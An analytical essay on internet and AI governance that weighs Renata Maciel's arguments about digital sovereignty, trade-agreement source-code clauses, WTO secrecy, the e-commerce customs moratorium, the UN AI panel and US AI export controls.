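Others at the session were much more suspicious of sovereignty. Joyce Chen of APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, said it was often a "code word for something else", without saying what. Vinicius Fortuna, an engineering lead at Google whom Digital Watch lists as a speaker, called it "almost like incompatible with Internet as a whole", because everyone online depends on others. Fortuna gave the example of China, which can do without Google and Wikipedia because it built its own services.

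Lambert feared that the GDC, by strengthening sovereignty over domestic networks, "may give cover to state shutdowns". Iran had just cut off nearly 90 million people from the outside world while its domestic network kept banks and messaging running. But Lambert said that people in Canada use "sovereignty" to mean depending less on other countries' infrastructure, and had no objection to that.

Maciel replied that sovereignty and fragmentation do not necessarily go together. She said the demands for autonomy had arisen after more than a decade in which the digital economy lowered prices but also eroded rights and concentrated wealth. "We ignore them for far too long," she said. She considered many of the demands legitimate, but left open whether "sovereignty" was the right name for them.

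These positions conflict less than they seem to. Chen was talking about motives and said "often", while Maciel denied only that autonomy must lead to fragmentation. A single country that gained autonomy and stayed connected would prove Maciel right but do little to reassure Chen. It is more useful to ask which measures fragment the internet and how often.

To answer it, researchers could list the measures that governments have adopted in the name of digital sovereignty and check, after each one, whether networks still exchanged data, whether domain names still worked, which foreign services users lost and which suppliers firms lost. They would also need to look at governments that did not invoke sovereignty. Christian Dawson of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, gives one case in the feedback on the IGF's *Draft Recommendations arising from the 2025 PNIF cycle* (2025).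 Italy's Piracy Shield system required real-time blocking of domain names, and the authorities put that policy under review after complaints of overreach and technical harm. The system was meant to protect copyright, so a government can damage the internet without appealing to sovereignty. The same feedback includes an unsigned proposal that policymakers put every intervention through a "fragmentation impact assessment", which would produce some of the missing evidence.

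Chen's suspicion has to be tested differently, by comparing a sovereignty law's stated purpose with the powers it gives officials and how they use them. Lambert's suspicion would gain support if governments began citing the GDC to defend shutdowns. The text gives them little basis for doing so, since paragraph 29(d) commits them to refrain from shutdowns, but Lambert's complaint that governments face no consequences for shutdowns still applies.

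The kind of measure a state takes probably matters more than what it is called. *Infrastructural power*, a 2025 article in Internet Policy Review, classifies the ways states try to control internet infrastructure, including subsidising new connections that bypass a foreign chokepoint, creating smaller local hubs and hijacking a point of control. A new connection adds a route and leaves the old ones open, whereas a government that hijacks a point of control can switch it off.

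Iran is the hardest case for Maciel. Local services make a country less dependent on foreign companies, but they also make it easier for its government to cut the country off from the global internet, because banks and shops can keep operating. Her demand for social control over sovereignty policies is meant to address this, but it offers little protection where the government is unaccountable. Fortuna said that sanctions push countries like Iran into building their own systems. This is close to Maciel's argument about Huawei, and it means that foreign governments can also cause a country's separation.

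Two later contributions to the network supported her view of where the demands come from. Alexandre Costa Barbosa, a researcher, told the meeting on 4 September that the concentration of data processing in US companies had prompted sovereignty agendas around the world, according to the IGF's *Summary of the discussion* (2025). In October Bruna Martins dos Santos, who helps run the network, said that some countries in the Global South feel that technology companies treat their people's rights less carefully than the rights of people elsewhere. These contributions explain why governments want autonomy, but they don't show how governments use it.

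### Data centres and the layers of AI

Maciel applied the argument to AI and data at CPDP LatAm, a Latin American data protection conference, on 13 August 2026. Data Privacy Brasil, which organised the panel with Diplo, paraphrases her remarks in *The Data Trilemma*, a post that also includes its own commentary and other speakers' views. According to the post, she divided AI into hardware and computing capacity, models, the interfaces through which applications use them, and language and content. She said export controls and other economic security measures affect each layer differently and make it harder for Global South countries to get advanced technology and take part in producing AI.

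She also warned that data centres on national soil do not guarantee sovereignty, development or economic security, though they can help a country enforce its laws and boost its digital economy. The CLOUD Act, which covers access to data that providers store abroad, may still allow US authorities to obtain data held in Brazil. More of the value comes from developing algorithms and platforms than from processing data. She wanted an industrial policy that distinguishes foreign from domestic data centres and public from private ones, and that works alongside Brazil's bill on competition in digital markets.

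Figures from another panellist, Cristiane Rauen of Brazil's industry ministry, lend this some support. Rauen said that Brazil has 554 data centres, yet 86 per cent of its industrial data goes unused, compared with 70 per cent globally. The 86 per cent figure comes from a public consultation, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Brazil has more difficulty using data than storing it.

Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, disagreed more fundamentally with the official enthusiasm. Venturini argued that large data centres leave countries as dependent as before and damage the local environment, and that sovereignty should include people's right to decide whether to adopt AI at all. Maciel's industrial policy would help Brazil earn more from AI, while Venturini doubted that joining the digital economy on present terms would clearly benefit communities.

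## AI and data rules made in trade and security policy

Maciel's main criticism of the UN forums is that they are losing their subject matter to trade negotiations and economic-security policy, where she argues governments now make many of the rules on data flows, privacy, source code and AI. She adds that the IGF has done little about this.

At the EuroDIG workshop in May 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Workshop 11* (2025), Maciel said that "digital policy in recent years has become an instrument of economic statecraft". Economic statecraft is the use of economic and technology policy to reach foreign-policy goals. She described the officials who write these policies as well-intentioned but having no idea what internet governance is, and said she despaired when she talked to colleagues at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

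Six weeks later, she raised this complaint at the IGF in Lillestrøm. According to the IGF (2025) captions, she said the forum "has not really responded over the last ten years" as discussion of data flows, algorithms, privacy and AI moved into trade negotiations. She called those negotiations "not transparent, not accountable, not multi-stakeholder" and described the move itself as a fragmentation of internet governance.

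### How digital rules got into trade agreements

Maciel traces the history of digital trade rules in her July 2025 slides. The WTO's agreements of the 1990s apply to parts of the digital economy, but its work programme on e-commerce was exploratory. Governments that wanted new rules therefore wrote them into regional and bilateral agreements, using a template supplied by the United States. US trade negotiators had a mandate from 2002 to remove and prevent trade barriers, and technology and entertainment companies lobbied hard for strong intellectual property protection and little government interference.

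The United States later left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement it had helped to write. The other eleven countries kept most of the text in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which took effect in 2018. Much of the rule-making moved to the Asia-Pacific region. Some countries there have since signed digital economy agreements that cover AI and digital identity, though these mostly commit governments to cooperate.

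In her March 2026 slides, Maciel counts 74 trade agreements with provisions on cross-border data flows, out of 477 in a research database. Most agreements still have no such rules, but the existing ones affect large economies. A 2022 survey she also cites found provisions on digital inclusion in only 5 of 379 agreements, so negotiators have paid far more attention to moving data than to who benefits from it. Maciel wants trade rules to align with WSIS and the GDC.

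### How a source-code clause can limit AI regulation

The CPTPP bars member governments from demanding access to the source code of software owned by someone from another member country as a condition of importing, selling or using that software. The rule covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. It is meant to protect companies' trade secrets.

Suppose a CPTPP member worries about AI products that screen job applicants and passes a law requiring developers to give a regulator their source code before selling such products. A developer's home government could bring a dispute. If it won and the country kept the law, that government could withdraw trade benefits. A country can therefore keep such a law despite the clause, but it risks losing trade benefits, so a small exporting country may drop the idea before it reaches parliament.

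The regulator could still test the product from outside, ask for documents, or order the developer to change the code. The country could also rely on the agreement's general exceptions, but it would have to justify the law under them. The version in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects algorithms as well as source code, but lets a regulator demand access for a specific investigation or inspection. That would help an official who suspects one product of discrimination, but it fits less easily with a law that requires routine inspection of every product.

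It is also unclear how far such clauses apply to current AI. A model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which are not source code in the ordinary sense, and negotiators drafted the CPTPP clause before large language models existed. If "source code" excludes weights, the clause shields less of what an AI regulator needs to see than critics fear. Data Privacy Brasil's *The intersection between AI regulation in the South and digital trade clauses*, notes from a panel of critics, links the clauses to weaker algorithmic accountability but says their effects on developing countries that are still drafting AI laws remain unclear.

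In the March slides, Maciel suggests that developing countries negotiate more targeted exceptions to digital trade rules, including some for particular sectors, and accept binding rules in return for enforceable help implementing them. She also suggests that they bargain as regions, because a poor country negotiating alone usually has to work from a richer country's template.

### Closed documents at the WTO

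As evidence of secrecy, Maciel said at EuroDIG that observers cannot attend WTO negotiations and that the documents are "not public, not even online". She said that Canada, New Zealand and Ukraine had tried to change this, but that governments that defend the multistakeholder approach at the IGF had not supported them.

She did not name the proposal, but the three countries, New Zealand, Canada and Ukraine, match the sponsors of *Transparency in WTO Negotiations and Application to the JSI E-Commerce Negotiation* (2020). It concerned e-commerce negotiations among some WTO members. The sponsors wanted participants to publish the consolidated draft, with disputed wording in brackets and no country names attached. Each government could still keep its own proposals confidential. The sponsors pointed out that the WTO had regularly published drafts in earlier negotiations, such as those on customs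 procedures. They argued that without a public text, outsiders would speculate about the contents and negotiators would lose the benefit of outsiders' knowledge.

The proposal seems to have failed in its main aim. Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the negotiations, reported in *Joint Statement Initiative on E-commerce* (2020) that the consolidated text had gone to participants on 7 December 2020. They cited a document portal open to all WTO members as evidence of transparency, but the portal did not help people outside government. Negotiators settled a text in July 2024, after more than five years, and that text is public, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *WTO E-commerce Joint Statement Initiative*. Anyone could therefore read the agreement by the time Maciel spoke, but it was too late to influence it.

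Her charge of inconsistency is harder to support. The European Union and Switzerland did not sponsor the 2020 proposal, but that does not show they opposed it, and it is unclear who did oppose it. In July 2023 both joined Canada, the United Kingdom and five others in proposing easier public access to WTO documents in general. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement of Canada* (2023) defends that proposal by arguing that the WTO is "much less transparent" than other international organisations. It is unclear whether WTO members adopted the proposal.

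In the same statement, Canada said that informal meetings on reforming the WTO's dispute system had let governments meet as often as needed and speak more candidly, and that formalising them too soon would risk the progress made. This is a good reason to keep conversations private but a weak one for keeping drafts secret, because the 2020 proposal would not have affected the conversations, and an unattributed text does not reveal who has offered what.

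Maciel's list of what the WTO was negotiating in May 2025 also wrongly includes data flows and source code. According to an unsigned Digital Watch page, *WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce close to finalising negotiations*, talks on both stopped when the United States withdrew its support to preserve room for domestic policy, and participants left the subjects for later. Jose and Kaukab (2025) report in *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization* that WTO members have mostly compared experiences on AI. The clauses most likely to restrict AI regulation are therefore in regional and bilateral agreements. The US reversal gives some support to Maciel's concern about these clauses, since the government that had spread such rules decided it might need more freedom to regulate.

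### The e-commerce agreement and the customs moratorium in 2026

The e-commerce agreement still has no formal place in the WTO. Its supporters want it to become a plurilateral agreement, which would bind only the members that join. Adding one to the WTO's rules requires the consent of all members. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose 2026) reports that in March 2026, 67 of the 92 members that had taken part in the negotiations announced a way to apply the agreement among themselves in the meantime. Maciel commented on a draft of Jose's report, so the report is not completely independent of her.

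The interim arrangement has itself started a dispute. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status, while Singapore and China defended the arrangement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States said the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, had no authority to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives countries' formal acceptances, and the European Union said she did.

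The WTO's moratorium on customs duties on "electronic transmissions", such as downloaded films and software, has lapsed. Members had repeatedly renewed it since 1998 but never agreed whether it covered only the transmitted data or also the value of the content. Opponents, mostly developing countries, said the moratorium cost them revenue and made it harder to protect young digital industries. Supporters said duties would raise costs for small businesses and be difficult to collect, and that governments could use value-added tax instead.

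At the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, the United States wanted to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two more years. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the US government's account, blames those two countries for blocking a deal among 164 members. Jose describes a narrower gap, since the United States had dropped its demand for a permanent ban, and India and South Africa had stopped insisting that the moratorium expire. Türkiye said in May that it would not block a temporary extension. But the October meeting ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

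In Lillestrøm, Maciel had warned that losing the moratorium would make films and music more expensive. Jose does not expect countries to start charging duties immediately, because doing so is difficult in practice. Many have also promised not to. Twenty-three members made that commitment to one another from 8 May, and the United States has sought permanent commitments in bilateral deals with Japan, Malaysia, Switzerland and others.

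This fits Maciel's older worry about small forums better than her complaint about the WTO. The WTO is secretive, but any member can block a decision there, while a country negotiating alone with the United States has much less bargaining power.

### Replies to Maciel

Jacques Beglinger, a EuroDIG board member and former secretary of the Swiss IGF, spoke directly after Maciel at the workshop. He saw some benefit in using the São Paulo method in other international negotiations, but feared that stretching it too far would turn it into a "bone of contention" among the usual blocs. Governments might then start fighting over it in digital policy too, where he thought it worked to a certain extent. Nnenna Nwakanma, a long-standing participant in these forums, disagreed and wanted to extend the guidelines to other areas of governance, since the internet no longer belongs only to scientists and academics.

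Beglinger's warning applies more to Nwakanma than to Maciel. Using the method in negotiations on oceans or climate would expand it, but Maciel wants it used for data flows and source code, which internet governance forums have discussed for years. Her first demand is also modest, because a government can publish a draft without giving anyone else a vote.

Sébastien Bachollet of the Internet Society's French chapter said the internet governance community had to use the guidelines itself, in national IGFs and at ICANN, before it could persuade anyone else to. A working example would help, but trade negotiations follow a separate timetable. A country that signs a source-code clause in the meantime may be bound by it for many years.

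Maciel's claim that the IGF has not responded is too strong on AI, because the forum has had a policy network on the subject since 2023. She has a better case on trade. Participants did form a dynamic coalition on trade and the internet in the late 2010s, but a volunteer group has no way to make negotiators listen. After Maciel spoke in Lillestrøm, the moderator, Bruna Martins dos Santos, agreed that the fragmentation network had not really addressed the economic side. The forum could invite trade officials and discuss any published drafts, but it could not make the WTO publish drafts.

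### The UN's AI panel and dialogue

After months of negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain, the General Assembly agreed by consensus on 26 August 2025 to create the two AI bodies envisaged in the GDC: an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*). The panel assesses existing research but does not prescribe policy. The Dialogue, which IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* describes as an inclusive space, brings together governments and other groups to discuss AI governance. Maciel does not appear to have commented publicly on either body.

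The UN sought the panel's 40 experts through an open call, and they come from universities, industry, civil society and the technical community. ITU reports that their findings laid the groundwork for the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres drew attention to how fast AI is developing, how concentrated power over it is, and how persuasive falsehoods made with it are. According to Data Privacy Brasil, Jamila Venturini also said at the data protection conference in August that the panel's report showed no scientific evidence of macroeconomic gains from introducing AI into production.

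Participants in Geneva discussed the findings under four themes but made no binding rules. The IGF, which is a UN forum, had already been discussing AI governance for years, although Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, told UN News (2026) that the Dialogue was the UN's first platform for discussing it.

The preparations repeated some of the problems of the GDC consultations. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Participation Challenge Facing the UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that more than 600 people registered for one online consultation and about 300 attended another, with three minutes for each speaker. On 12 May, many who had registered to speak were not on the speakers' list, and the organisers had not published their criteria for choosing speakers. The group accepts that a global consultation cannot hear everyone, but suggests publishing the criteria, as NETmundial+10 did,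 and giving priority to coalitions that speak for many organisations.

The two bodies include developing countries in the discussion of AI, while many of those countries have no place in the small groups of rich countries that also discuss it. But the two bodies don't solve the problem Maciel describes. Even if everyone in Geneva agreed that regulators should inspect AI systems before sale, a CPTPP member would still have to comply with the agreement's source-code clause.

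### US export controls as a test of economic statecraft

In her July 2025 slides, Maciel writes that "economic statecraft is technology statecraft". US export controls on AI are a good test of that claim, and of her view that governments now use technology policy mainly to strengthen the state. Her essay on sovereignty discusses the first case, the diffusion rule of January 2025. The comparison below, drawn from later events, is not hers.

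The diffusion rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could trade advanced AI chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, were largely barred from buying them. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not of openly published weights.

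Much of this fits her account. The US government used other countries' dependence on American chips to shape who could build advanced AI, and the Commerce Department issued the rule before taking public comments on it. Most developing countries, including Brazil and India, were in the middle group, but Switzerland, Poland and Israel were too, so the grouping did not simply separate North from South.

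The withdrawal of the rule in May 2025 is harder to interpret. The companies that opposed the rule largely got their way, which suggests that the state does not always override business for long. However, one of the Commerce Department's stated reasons was that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The government was still using American technology in foreign policy, but in a different way.

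The Commerce Department then applied the controls to an American company's own products. On 12 June 2026 it used them to force Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. That month's executive order had called for voluntary government access to top models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice.

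This case strongly supports Maciel's claim about where governments make AI rules. A trade department used powers meant for exports to decide whether two models could stay on the market, with no multistakeholder process. The case also shows the risk of renting AI from abroad, because foreign customers had no copy of the models of their own.

This case is weaker evidence for her account of why governments act. Officials may restrict a powerful model to gain an advantage over rivals, to keep it away from criminals, or both, and we cannot tell which from the use of export controls. Maciel lists national security among the legitimate reasons for restricting data, but questions whether governments keep such measures narrow. To judge whether this one was narrow, outsiders would need to know what risk the department had found and what changed before 1 July.
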